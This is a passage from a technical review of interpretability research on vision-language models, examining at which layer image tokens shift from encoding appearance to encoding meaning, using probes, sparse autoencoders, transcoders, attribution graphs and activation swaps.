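For "left" and "right", by contrast, accuracy fell from 82% to 49% when a grey image replaced the picture, so this control can detect when a model is using vision. Nobody has yet published this control for the features at layer 21.

### What the code or a rerun could settle

The quickest check is to edit layer 10 with a scale of 1. If the answers change, the code does something the formula leaves out. The code would also show whether layer 10 had its own SAE, which positions went into the pooled vectors and how the author chose the random features. The author refers to released code and promises the data and settings too. No independent replication, reply or revision that resolves these points appears to have come out by October 2026.

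A rerun would take little compute, since the author puts training the SAE at under five GPU hours. A researcher could train a separate SAE for each layer, report how much of the variation in that layer's vectors it fails to capture, and add the missing part back before editing. If layer 10 still collapsed under small edits and layer 21 did not, the difference between the layers would be real. The probe needs different labels, such as the shape or position of an object, and one fixed question for all pictures. Without these changes, its accuracy would not be evidence of when meaning appears.

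Removing the pattern features changed 57% of the answers, a result worth following up even if everything else failed. Doubling or halving features on the synthetic questions changed only 10% to 15%. Reconstruction error alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because it should affect all these edits about equally. Some of the pattern features probably carry information that the model needs at that depth, but they don't seem specific to patterns. If the seven question types were equally common in the test, pattern questions made up about 14% of it, so at least half of the answers to the other types must have changed too. The author also reports that the global features are active almost every time the pattern features are, which fits general-purpose features better than a circuit for one kind of reasoning.

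A narrower version of the probe result also holds. By the middle of Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear classifier can identify the type of question the model has received almost perfectly. Probe accuracy can rise abruptly in other models as well. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* found that it jumped at roughly the same layers across different tasks within each model, and suggests that the type of processing may change there. But a change in how a model handles a question is compatible with any of the views about when its image tokens acquire meaning, so the probe results are not evidence that they acquire it at layer 21.

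## The view that there is no single boundary

On this view, most layers of the network encode both appearance and meaning. In the photograph of the dog on the sofa, the vectors for the dog's patches would encode "dog" by some middle layer and still encode "brown" and "curly" near the end. Each property would become readable and usable at its own depth, so "dog", "asleep" and "on the sofa" would each have a different boundary.

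Traces of colour in a late layer are only weak evidence for this view, because information tends to stay in the residual stream once a layer has added it. Stronger evidence would be that late layers still use the colour, or that appearance and meaning follow separate routes to the answer.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, tried to map such routes in Gemma 3 4B, whose language model has 34 layers and receives 256 image tokens per picture. They replaced the feed-forward block of every layer with a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates what the block does. Unlike an SAE, which reproduces its own input, a transcoder takes the block's input x and predicts the block's output:

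z = TopK(ReLU(Ex + b)), TC(x) = Dz + c ≈ MLP(x)

MLP is the original block, and TopK keeps the 48 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each transcoder has 163,840 features and was trained on a mixture of plain text, captioned photographs and questions about images. Because each feature has an input side and an output side, researchers can calculate how much a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later one.

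They build an attribution graph for a single picture and prompt as follows.

1. They run the model and record which features are active at each layer and position.

2. They freeze the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the on/off state of each ReLU at their values for this input. What remains is a linear system, so the contributions to any feature simply add up.

3. For each source feature s and later target t they compute

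   A(s → t) = a(s) × [d(s) · J · g(t)]

   where a(s) is the source's activation, d(s) is the direction it writes, J is the frozen network in between and g(t) is the direction the target reads. If a(s) is 4 and the bracket is 0.5, the source contributes 2 to the target's input.

4. They discard weak links, which usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features. Human experts then look at the pictures and texts that activate each feature most, name the feature, and merge those with similar roles into a few nodes.

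The part of each block's output that its transcoder misses enters the graph as a separate error node.

### Joint features from layer 20

In the early layers of Gemma, most features were specific to images or to text. Features that combined visual and semantic content appeared only from about layer 20, a relative depth of 0.59. In the graph for a picture of Mars, a general planet detector fed into more specific visual features, which converged on a single feature that represented both the planet's appearance and the word "Mars". That feature contributed most to the output.

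A link between pictures and words emerges at layer 20, which is almost as deep in relative terms as the proposed interface at layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B. This link need not mark the perceptual-semantic boundary, because a feature that responds to pictures of Mars already identifies an object, whether or not it also responds to the name. For simple content, the link may also form earlier. When Yang and colleagues traced an addition problem shown as an image, they found features for numerals in the lower layers, including one for numbers from 0 to 5. Wybitul and colleagues found matches between words and pictures after only one layer of the same model, though they compared whole vectors, while transcoder features describe only what a feed-forward block adds.

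The main evidence for separate streams comes from the high layers, where sea otters, seals and beavers still activated shared features. A photograph of a sea otter also strongly activated a feature for sea lions. Yang and colleagues infer that the language model keeps a space organised by visual similarity, which merges with meaning only in the final layers.

The animals are a poor test of this because they are all swimming mammals, so they are similar in kind as well as in looks. A brown, curly cushion that activated a dog feature in a high layer would be more convincing. In another of their examples, a picture of Mars activated features for rockets and space shuttles. They describe this as a visual association, but Mars looks nothing like a shuttle, and the topic the two share is a semantic connection.

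### The six-fingered hand

Yang and colleagues showed Gemma a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is". The model incorrectly answered "5". The score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 1 and 7, so the model was not close to giving the correct answer.

Elsewhere they had found features that respond to groups of three objects, which suggests that the language model can represent a small count taken from a picture. In the graph for the hand, they found no feature for the number six or for six objects. A short path led from the image tokens to features for the look of a hand and for the number five, and from there to the output "5". Features for the number two were also active in the upper layers, perhaps because hands come in pairs.

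On this reading, the model never counts. The appearance of a hand activates "five" directly, without first activating a general concept of a hand. A visual feature would then activate a number without a stage at which the model converts the whole picture into concepts, as the parallel-streams account requires.

The explanation remains uncertain, though. According to the study's main text, features compete, and strong hand features overshadow a visual "6". According to its appendix, there is no sign of a six at all, and the vision encoder may have failed to pass on the extra finger. The obvious test is to suppress the hand feature and check whether "5" loses its lead, but the study's account of this case doesn't include that test.

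### Human labels and a replacement model

Yang and colleagues did intervene in other cases. In one, they suppressed the mid-layer visual features for Mars and activated those they had found for Earth, and the later features and the output changed to Earth. They ran all these experiments on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its feed-forward blocks, so the original model may behave differently wherever the transcoders approximate those blocks poorly. They judged the changes by inspection and reported no success rates.

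The labels also depend on people, and nobody measured whether two experts would name the same features or draw the same circuit. The early layers are the hardest to label, and Yang and colleagues say they lack a mature method for extracting colours and patterns there. Joint features may therefore seem scarce before layer 20 partly because the team could not interpret some of the features in those layers.

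In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained new transcoders on the same model, which missed about 5% of the variance in the blocks' outputs. A simple classifier using five properties of the resulting graphs ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The result comes from only 150 answers, labelled by GPT-5.

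Damianos and colleagues also paired photographs with questions that don't need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?", and removed the image patches that the transcoders ranked highest. The answers hardly changed. This is a weak control, since removing any patch should leave such answers unchanged. Their graphs contained few links from the image to the answer, which is better evidence that the method doesn't produce false visual pathways. Neither transcoder study tests whether one layer matters more than its neighbours.

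### Outlines, names and matching parts

A more quantitative case comes from the information that image tokens make available to the text. In attention, each position produces a key, which determines how strongly later positions match it, and a value, which is the content they receive. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested the image values of LLaVA-OneVision 7B on six tasks, training only a small classifier for the first. The model has 28 language-model layers, with four sets of values in each.

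| Task | What it requires | Input to the language model | Best image value | Original encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground segmentation | outline an object after five examples | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Co-segmentation | outline the object that several pictures share | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Semantic segmentation | find the patches that fit a class name | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Referring segmentation | find the patches that fit a description | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
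| Semantic correspondence | match the same part on two objects | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Temporal correspondence | follow an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The original encoder is SigLIP before LLaVA-OneVision's training altered it. The language model improves on its input in all six tasks but falls short of the original encoder in three. The comparison even favours the language model, because its figure is the best of 112 sets of values on the same data.

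Performance rises and then drops across the layers, but it peaks at different depths for different tasks. Semantic segmentation, which requires finding what a class name refers to, improves through the first 18 layers and then fluctuates. Foreground segmentation starts high, declines over the first ten layers, recovers over the next seven and falls again. Part matching improves sharply between layers 7 and 10 but loses much of that gain by layer 13. The best relative depth is therefore about 0.36 for part matching and above 0.6 for semantic segmentation.

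Between layers 10 and 17, the model gets better both at outlining objects and at finding the patches that fit a name. If there were a strict boundary in these layers, it would get worse at outlining. However, the tasks don't cleanly separate appearance from meaning. Liu and colleagues call all six tasks "perception-heavy", but finding the patches that fit "dog" also requires knowledge of the category.

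Artistic style is a cleaner example of appearance. In 234 questions, the model had to choose which of two pictures shared the style of a third. It answered 53.8% correctly, barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues' breakdown of the answers implies that comparing the averaged image values directly gave the right answer 81.1% of the time. In a third of the questions, this comparison picked the right picture and the model picked the wrong one. Information about style therefore reaches the language model, but the model often fails to use it.

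The late drop may have causes other than a conversion into meaning. Some image keys hardly vary between pictures. Blocking text tokens from attending to these keys in the last ten layers raised the model's score on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking them in the first eight layers lowered it to 65.1. Late image tokens therefore seem to contain some material that interferes with the model's answers, while the early ones supply something those answers depend on.

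### Questions that strengthen colour in late layers

If appearance only lingers in the residual stream, late layers should leave it alone. Song and colleagues found that they can strengthen it when a question comes before the picture. The study built a direction for each colour and shape in its synthetic images from the average vectors of the objects:

V(a) = mean over objects with attribute a − mean over all objects

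After rescaling V(a) to length 1, they measured how far an object's image tokens pointed along it. The instruction "Focus on the color of each object in the image" strengthened the direction for the object's colour, and a matching instruction about shape did the same for its shape. A question such as "What object is left of the blue square?" strengthened both directions for the object it referred to, though it mentioned neither that object's colour nor its shape. This began in late layers, several layers after the image tokens had begun to mark that object as relevant. Directions for colours and shapes absent from the picture changed much less.

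To test whether this affects the answer, they stopped updating the object's vectors from a chosen layer onward and compared the model's score for the correct colour with its score for the colour of another object in the picture. The gap narrowed whichever layer the freeze began at, even in the final layers. Freezing also blocks every other update at those positions, so weaker colour information may not account for the whole loss. Adding a colour or shape direction by hand had a more specific effect, shifting the model's confidence much more at the object in question than at another object, most strongly in late layers.

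These results are hard to reconcile with the view that colour information fades once meaning has formed. They are less decisive about whether the network keeps the particular shade, because a direction for "red" could represent only the named category. The effect also can't occur when the picture comes first, as it usually does.

Even with the text first, the benefit can be small. When Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA-OneVision a sentence saying that a picture showed a highway at night, the segmentation score of its image values rose from 63.4 to 68.2. For daytime streets, the equivalent sentence raised the score by only 0.7 points. An irrelevant sentence about croissants and tea slightly lowered both scores.

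### Text directions inside image tokens

Text may also interfere with image information. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that training pushes image tokens too close to text. They took the vectors of words in captions and found the directions along which these vary most, called principal components. They then measured how much of each image token lies within the space those directions span:

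share = ‖part of (v − m) inside the text space‖ / ‖v − m‖

Here v is the image token and m is the average text vector. The share was high in the early and middle layers but dropped sharply when the top few components were left out. Those components were nearly the same for every caption dataset tested, which suggests that they reflect language in general rather than the content of any picture.

Saini and colleagues next trained a probe at each layer to recognise 80 kinds of object from the image tokens. For ordinary tokens, the probe did worse in the middle and late layers. After they removed the top text components, it did better at every layer. They conclude that language had been masking fine visual detail.

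But the probe tested for categories such as "dog" and "table", which are semantic information. On a boundary account, such information should become easier to read as image tokens move through the network, and here it became harder. Removing components also cannot restore lost information, because any linear probe that works on the reduced vectors has an equivalent that works on the full ones by giving the removed directions zero weight. The categories must therefore have been present in the full vectors, and the probe generalised better once the interfering directions were removed.

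Removing the text components while the model runs reduces hallucinations. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with at least one invented object fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B it fell from 35.2% to 29.8%. LLaVA's captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present (75.1% instead of 77.9%), so some of its improvement may come from naming fewer objects. VISTA, an existing method that doesn't remove text components, reduced LLaVA's rate to 46.4%. The improvement is therefore compatible with the proposed geometry but doesn't rule out other explanations.

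### Separate streams and how far they merge

Other measurements suggest that image and text vectors stay mostly separate. *Through the LENS* (2026) divides a layer's vectors into small neighbourhoods and counts those that contain both kinds. In LLaVA, the share was 0% at layer 8, 0.6% at layer 16 and 5.7% at layer 29. The mixed neighbourhoods it examined grouped image patches with related words.

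The text and image streams also develop at different layers. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) paired images with descriptions in several languages. The words began to decode into English within the first five layers, while the image tokens stayed close to their starting point and decoded into object names only later. In PaliGemma, which has 18 layers, Shanbhag and colleagues saw text tokens change abruptly at layer 7 while image tokens barely changed.

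The separation between image and text representations isn't universal. According to *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026), image tokens gradually merge with text when they enter as part of the input sequence, but stay separate at every depth when a model injects visual features layer by layer. Separate image representations can also encode meaning, as Yang's visual feature for Mars shows, so their distance from text doesn't measure how much information about appearance remains.

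### The reply that one kind of information dominates

Someone who places the boundary in the middle layers, as Palacios and colleagues do, can accept nearly all of this. A boundary requires only that meaning come to outweigh appearance, even if appearance never vanishes. Suppose that, on some common scale, colour information falls from 1.0 to 0.6 across the network and category information rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Both are present at every layer, but the point where the curves cross would be a boundary.

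*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) defines this idea precisely. It separates information about the answer into four parts: what only the image supplies, what only the text supplies, what both supply, and what emerges only from combining them. A layer is a turning layer if the image-only part peaks there and the text-only part makes up more than a chosen share of the total at the final layer. A model may have no turning layer, because it could end with mostly shared information instead.

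The reply is sound, so coexistence alone can't refute a boundary. But the reply requires a common scale for appearance and meaning. This definition doesn't provide one, because it compares where information comes from, not what it is about. "Dog" and "brown" both count as visual if the model gets them from the picture. Without such a scale, we can't tell from a colour probe at 95% and a category probe at 90% which kind of information dominates.

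### Predictions that separate the accounts

A graded account has to predict more than coexistence, or almost any result would fit it. If properties really develop on their own schedules, it should differ from a boundary account in at least these ways:

| Experiment | A single boundary | A graded account |
|---|---|---|
| Track when colour, category and relation become usable | all change within a few layers | they change at separate depths |
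| Edit only the colour of the dog at late image tokens | the answer to a colour question rarely changes | the colour answer changes and "dog" stays |
| Put the question first and ask about colour instead of kind | the crossing stays at the same depth | the crossing moves |

The limited evidence on the first row favours the graded account. *V-SEAM* (2025) found in two VLMs that information about objects aligns across image and text earlier than information about relations and attributes. Attributes include colour, so the order isn't simply appearance first and meaning later. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) used the logit lens and found that the depth at which meanings emerge varies from object to object. For one plate, "plate", "white" and "round" all became readable from the middle layers onward. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports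 that one group of concepts is easiest to steer at layer 19 and another at layer 33, with no clear difference in meaning between the groups.

Song's experiments bear on the other two rows, since colour directions still affected the answer in late layers and grew stronger when the prompt called for them. The experiments didn't locate a crossing, and they used coloured shapes, for which colour is often part of the answer. A fuller test would show one model a brown dog, a black dog and a brown cushion with the dog's outline. It would swap only colour or only category at every layer, ask about each in turn, and measure both effects by how often the answer follows the swap. If the colour and category curves crossed within the same few layers for many objects and several models, that would be strong evidence against the graded account.

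## Why studies place the boundary at different depths

Researchers place the boundary at depths ranging from the input of the language model to almost nine-tenths of the way through it. In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou (2026) proposed layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B as the boundary. The table lists this proposal alongside the main results behind the other views. Each relative depth is the reported layer divided by the number of layers the researchers counted.

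| Study | Test | Vectors examined | Model | Reported layer | Relative depth (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krojer and colleagues | nearest words in whole sentences | image tokens | 15 VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0 | 0 |
| Palacios and colleagues | clustering by class | last position | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 |
| Palacios and colleagues | clustering by class | last position | InternVL2 8B | 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
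| Palacios and colleagues | clustering by class | last position | OneVision 4B | 20 of 36 | 0.56 |
| Zhou | probe for the type of question | average over all positions | Qwen3-VL-8B | 21 of 36 | 0.58 |
| Yang and colleagues | features that join pictures and words | features at every position | Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 34 | 0.59 |
| Neo and colleagues | logit lens | image tokens on the object | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 25.7 of 33 | 0.78 |
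| Neo and colleagues | logit lens | image tokens on the object | Qwen2-VL-2B | 25.1 of 29 | 0.87 |

LLaVA-1.5 7B appears in three of these rows, at 0, 0.38 and 0.78, so differences between models can't explain the whole spread. Two of those rows concern the same vectors, the image tokens, and differ only in the lens. The measured depth also depends on the threshold. Krojer and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between an image token and its nearest words typically increases with depth. If they had required a high similarity instead of asking a judge whether the words fit, they would have placed the boundary deeper.

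The remaining differences in depth may arise because a layer can hold information that the model doesn't use there, or because the image, question and last token positions change at different depths. The architecture or the task may also affect where a study finds the boundary.

### Information a probe can read and information the model uses

A probe and the later layers of a model receive the same vector but can respond to different parts of it. If that vector, h, changes by a small amount δ, the probe's score for "dog" changes by w · δ, where w is the direction the probe has learned. The model's own score for the answer "dog" changes by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of that score with respect to h. The probe's training fits w to the labels without using g.

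As a toy example, suppose a probe reads a two-number activation along w = (1, 0), the model's later layers read it along g = (0, 1), and the activation changes by δ = (2, 0). The probe's score rises by 2, while the model's score stays the same. Such a probe could identify the animal in every picture even if the later layers used none of the information it relied on.

Xu and colleagues measured both readability and use in four recent VLMs, two from the Qwen3.5 family and two from Gemma 4. They drew scenes for four tasks: naming the colour of a marked shape, choosing the side with more dots, saying where one shape lies relative to another, and identifying a partly hidden shape. The models averaged between 87.2% and 91.4% on these tasks without writing out any reasoning. For each task, the researchers also made pairs of pictures that differ only in the feature that determines the answer.

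The probes read the averaged image tokens and the swaps replaced those same tokens, so token position can't explain why probes could still decode some labels at the last block tested, where the swaps had become less reliable.

Some of this follows from the architecture alone. The answer comes from the last position, which can draw on image tokens only through later attention steps. No attention steps follow the final block, so swapping image tokens there can't change the answer, whatever they contain. By that point, any VLM of this design no longer uses its image tokens, but a probe may still be able to read them because the residual stream tends to keep what earlier layers wrote. How early the effect of a swap starts to fade varies between models and is worth measuring.

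The swap results are based on few examples. Xu and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both pictures, which left between 18 and 75 pairs per test. With 22 pairs swapped in both directions, one different outcome changes the result by about 2.3 percentage points. The measure counts how often a swap shifts the scores towards the donor's answer, not how far, so it can be high even if the model's answers stay the same.

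### What control tasks and matched donors add

A control task with meaningless labels, such as Zhou's shuffled question types, can rule out memorisation by the probe but not reliance on the wording of the question. A probe trained on the question alone tests for that reliance. Xu and colleagues found that their question-only probe did better on the partly hidden shapes than on the other tasks, because the list of possible answers in the question reveals something about the shape. Without this control, some of the picture probe's accuracy on that task would have been mistaken for perception.

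Unlike the two checks, which concern only the probe, the swaps involve the model's answer. Subtracting the effect of a control donor with the original's label removes most of the effect that any foreign vector would have. The match is imperfect because the real donor shares the original's scene and the control donor doesn't, so the two swaps may disturb the model to different degrees.

### Bounding the errors that come from unused evidence

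Xu and colleagues swapped vectors only where the model had answered correctly. *Encoded but Unused* instead covers cases where LLaVA-1.6-7B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a wrong answer about an object's colour, material or shape. In each case, either the image tokens lacked the evidence, or they had it and the model failed to use it.

The researchers detect evidence with a probe called VELens. It works in these steps.

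1. They apply the logit lens to each image token inside the object's outline box and rank the whole vocabulary.

2. For the correct value, say "red", they compute the share of competing colour words that it outranks. If "red" beats every form of nine of the ten other colours, the score is 0.9.

3. They average the scores over the box, which gives one number for each layer.

4. A logistic regression takes the numbers from all the layers and decides whether evidence for "red" is present. A separate probe decides whether the object itself is detectable.

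On held-out photographs, the best combination of probes reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one. The probes detected evidence for both the object and its correct attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Since the probes make mistakes, these percentages could be too high or too low. Let μ be the true share of errors with evidence present and m the share in which the probe finds none. Then

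m = a μ + r (1 − μ)

where a is how often the probe misses evidence that is there, and r is how often it correctly reports nothing when there is nothing to find. Because a μ can't be negative, m is at least r (1 − μ), and so

μ ≥ 1 − m / r

Nobody can observe r directly, so the researchers replace it with m₋, the share of the same errors in which the probe finds nothing after they add noise to the object's pixels. They chose noise mild enough that a person could still answer the question. They assume that r is at least as large as m₋, because a probe should fail to find evidence more often when it is absent than when it is only harder to see. For LLaVA, m is 0.156 and the published lower bound is 77.5%, which implies that m₋ was about 0.69. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%.

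The assumption could fail if LLaVA's image tokens encode that an object is a fire engine but not what colour it is. A probe for "red" might still give a positive result, because fire engines are usually red. Noise over the object damages that cue along with the colour, so the probe would detect red less often on the noisy picture than on a clean one whose tokens lack the colour. In that case, r would be smaller than m₋ and the lower bound would be too high. The probe also tests each value separately, so it may give a positive result for both the right colour and the wrong one that the model chose.

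A further experiment gives some independent support. The researchers increased attention from every text token to the object's image tokens by adding 2 to the attention scores at all layers, before the model turns them into weights. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected evidence and 12% of those where it had not, so the probe does identify errors that are easier to repair. But about three-quarters of the errors with evidence remained, and the researchers had to specify which image tokens contained the object.

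Xu and colleagues and *Encoded but Unused* thus describe different ways in which encoded information can go unused. When the model answers correctly, it may have taken what it needs from the image tokens by the middle layers, leaving a copy that a probe can still read, whereas when it answers wrongly, it may never have taken that information. The probe gives the same result in both cases, and neither result shows at which layer semantic information starts to affect the answer.

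The depth at which a property becomes readable also varies with the property and the model. In Qwen2.5-VL, evidence for material was strong in the early layers, while evidence for colour and for the object rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA, evidence for the object increased more gradually. In one LLaVA example, image tokens decoded to "hat" in the earliest layers and to "red" only later, the reverse of the order we would expect if processing moved from appearance to meaning.

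### Image tokens, question tokens and the last position

The last position in the prompt starts with no information about the picture, so a test there can't place the boundary at layer 0. The values of 0 and 0.38 for LLaVA-1.5 could both be correct, because 0 is the boundary for image tokens and 0.38 is the depth at which category information reaches the end of the prompt.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* gives the most direct evidence on position. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-4B on pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers, then swapped the vectors of the image tokens, the question tokens or the last token, one group at a time. They measured each swap by

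restoration = (p after − p before) / (p donor − p before)

Here p is the probability of the donor picture's answer. If p is 0.02 before the swap, 0.92 on the donor picture and 0.47 after the swap, restoration is (0.47 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02), or 0.5.

They also replaced the question tokens at every layer at once, so that the question tokens carried information from one picture and the image tokens carried information from the other. The answer therefore showed which set of tokens the model relied on.

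| Task | Answers that followed the question tokens, drawn shapes | Answers that followed the question tokens, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say how two objects are related in space | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the frame | 0% | 89.9% |

When the model names an object, the last position takes the information directly from the image tokens. Swapping image tokens changed the answer throughout the network, while swapping question tokens had no effect at any layer. For spatial relations, the information moves into the question tokens at intermediate layers, after which swapping image tokens no longer changes the answer. A study that tested only image tokens would therefore find that the image stops affecting the answer halfway through the network for a relation such as "left of the lamp", but keeps affecting it for an object such as "dog".

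The model's route for position in the frame differs between photographs and drawings. The researchers suggest that photographs contain distractors, so the model may first have to find the object it is being asked about. The comparison isn't entirely even, because they made the photographic pairs by mirroring pictures and used only left and right, while the drawings also included top and bottom.

The wording of the prompt can also change which tokens carry information about the image. When the prompt listed the possible answers, Qwen3-VL-4B began to pass object names through the question tokens as well. Xu and colleagues listed the choices and scored their letters, which may be one reason that swapping image tokens had less effect in late layers. The paper on pathways tested object naming in photographs with only 61 pairs, but it found the same result with 200 pairs for drawn shapes.

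The same experiments weaken some conclusions from attention knockout. When the researchers blocked the direct link between the last position and the image, the model used the question tokens instead and kept its accuracy. A harmless knockout can therefore mean either that the model wasn't using the link or that it had another route. This applies to the finding by Abhinandan and colleagues that Qwen3-VL-8B lost nothing when they cut that link. Having two routes may also explain why, as described earlier, Neo and colleagues found a larger direct link from image to answer than Zhang and colleagues did. Neo and colleagues asked for the names of objects, and the model uses the direct route for that kind of question.

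Zhou selected layer 21 with a probe that reads the question's type from an average that includes the question's tokens. The edits, however, change only the image tokens, which can't reflect the question's type. The layer where the type is easiest to read from the average is therefore a poor guide to where editing the image tokens should work best.

### DeepStack

DeepStack is the design by which Qwen3-VL adds visual features at several layers of the language model. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, describe the arrangement: features from blocks 8, 16 and 24 of the vision encoder enter the language model at layers 0, 1 and 2. For image position i this amounts to

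h(i, l) ← h(i, l) + C(l) v(i, b), for (b, l) = (8, 0), (16, 1), (24, 2)

where v(i, b) is the encoder's vector after block b and C(l) stands for the trained mapping into the language model's vector space.

In Qwen3-VL, "before the language model" no longer has a clear meaning, because an image token at layer 0 hasn't yet received all its visual input. If the middle blocks of its encoder hold more information about appearance than the last ones, as Li and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5's encoder, DeepStack also adds appearance information back after the language model has begun processing. Krojer and colleagues' result at the input may not carry over to Qwen3-VL, since none of the six off-the-shelf VLMs they tested belongs to that family.

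Other model designs also affect the measurement. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* reports that image and text vectors merge with depth only in some designs, but it bases this on three-dimensional projections, which can make groups look closer or further apart than they are. In PaliGemma, Shanbhag and colleagues measured an average attention weight of 0.00036 from image tokens to text tokens. If the image came first under a causal mask, that weight would be exactly zero, so PaliGemma's image tokens can apparently draw on the prompt, unlike LLaVA-1.5's.

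### Where models route the text in a picture

Steinberg and Gal used optical character recognition (reading text in images) to test whether such design choices change the depth at which visual information becomes usable. They compared three Qwen3-VL models with Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5-4B, both of which receive all their visual features at layer 0.

They started with photographs containing signs, labels and screens, and made a copy of each with the writing painted out. At every layer they subtracted one set of vectors from the other:

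Δh = h(original) − h(writing removed)

Over 315 photographs, they found the directions p along which these differences vary most. They then removed the strongest N directions while the model answered questions about other pictures:

h′ = h − Σ (h · p) p, summing over the N directions

If removing the directions at a layer makes reading accuracy collapse, information about the writing was passing along them at that layer. In Qwen3-VL-4B at layer 17, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation. When random boxes without writing were painted out instead, the strongest direction accounted for 12.3%, and removing it lowered reading accuracy by only 0.1 points. The directions therefore reflect the writing rather than the effect of painting over part of the image.

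The table gives the layer where removal did the most damage, that layer's calculated relative depth, and the loss in percentage points. All the directions came from the first set of pictures.

| Model | Scene text (EgoTextVQA) | Mixed text (OCRBench) | Infographics (InfoVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, 36 layers | layer 18 (0.50), −69.6 | layer 30 (0.83), −30.8 | layer 4 (0.11), −22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, 28 layers | layer 26 (0.93), −62.4 | layer 26 (0.93), −20.0 | layer 26 (0.93), −72.0 |
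| Phi-4, 32 layers | layer 8 (0.25), −44.3 | layer 1 (0.03), −4.0 | layer 10 (0.31), −18.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, 36 layers | layer 2 (0.06), −75.3 | layer 2 (0.06), −69.0 | layer 17 (0.47), −29.0 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most sensitive layer was layer 17 of 36, where reading accuracy fell from 92.0% to 42.3%. Steinberg and Gal conclude that the architecture determines the depth. In their account, DeepStack keeps adding features in the early layers, which delays reading until the middle of the network, while models that receive all the features at once must process written text immediately.

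Their results only partly support this. Within Qwen3-VL-4B, the worst layer ranges from a relative depth of 0.11 to 0.83 depending on the images, a wider range than the gap between the architectures on scene text. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen model also uses DeepStack, yet its worst layer is close to the output on all three image sets. They attribute this to its smaller capacity and report a second sensitive region between layers 8 and 15. Since all the DeepStack models come from one family, the comparison can't separate the effect of DeepStack from the effects of other differences in Qwen's training.

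The results for InternVL raise a larger doubt about the claim that it finishes routing text in its first few layers. Removing one direction at layer 2 cut reading by 68 points, but it also cut accuracy on a test of spatial relations from 69.2% to 25.0%, so that edit seems to damage vision in general. The control was a stronger edit that removed five directions across layers 19 to 22. It cut reading by 73.2 points but left counting, spatial relations and general questions within four points of normal. On these figures, the band specific to reading in InternVL lies between relative depths of 0.53 and 0.61, close to the band in Qwen3-VL-4B.

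The edits also apply to every token, including those the model generates, so a loss of accuracy near the output could mean that the model has read the word but can no longer produce it. This might explain the late peak in the smallest Qwen model. Another result suggests that the edits do more than remove one kind of information. Removing one direction across layers 16 to 20 of Qwen3-VL-4B lowered reading accuracy by 86.1 points, while removing three directions, including that one, lowered it by only 76.3.

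Some evidence suggests that models generally read text in late layers. According to *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), earlier research located visual functions in narrow blocks of two or three layers, with reading in the deepest block. Even if that holds, it doesn't establish the depth at which a model recognises an object such as a dog. The letters on a sign have shapes and also form words with meanings, so this experiment can't show whether the model is processing shape or meaning at the sensitive layers.

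The reading experiment does show that functions can separate at those layers. Removing five directions at layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3-VL-4B raised its accuracy on a counting test from 91.4% to 95.7% and lowered it on spatial relations from 81.5% to 79.5%. Shanbhag and colleagues also saw one intervention affect two tasks differently in PaliGemma. When they disabled the 20 attention heads that attend most to the image, the share of captions that another VLM judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on a question-answering task was 68% both before and after. A boundary measured by what the model loses can therefore depend on which task the researchers test.

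### One model, every test and every position

Published studies have run parts of the experiment that would separate these causes. Xu and colleagues ran two tests, probes and swaps, at one kind of position. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* covers three kinds of position with one main test. No study discussed here has combined these tests and positions with both lenses on the same pictures.

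LLaVA-1.5 7B would be a good model to start with because it already accounts for more than half the range in the table. The pictures would come in matched pairs, some showing a brown dog and a brown cat in the same pose on the same sofa, and others a brown dog and a black dog. At each of the 32 layers, researchers would apply a linear probe, the logit lens, LatentLens and a swap to three groups: the image tokens on the animal, the question tokens and the last position. With 500 pairs swapped in both directions, the swaps alone would take 500 × 2 × 32 × 3 = 96,000 runs for one question, though each run can stop at the first word of the answer.

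Swapping whole vectors can show at which layer the image tokens stop affecting the output, but not at which layer category becomes usable. Replacing all the image tokens at layer 0 is equivalent to showing the model the other picture, so the output will always change accordingly, whether those tokens carry meaning or only colours and edges. To find the layer where category becomes usable, the researchers would also need an edit that changes only the category, for instance along a direction learned from the matched pairs.

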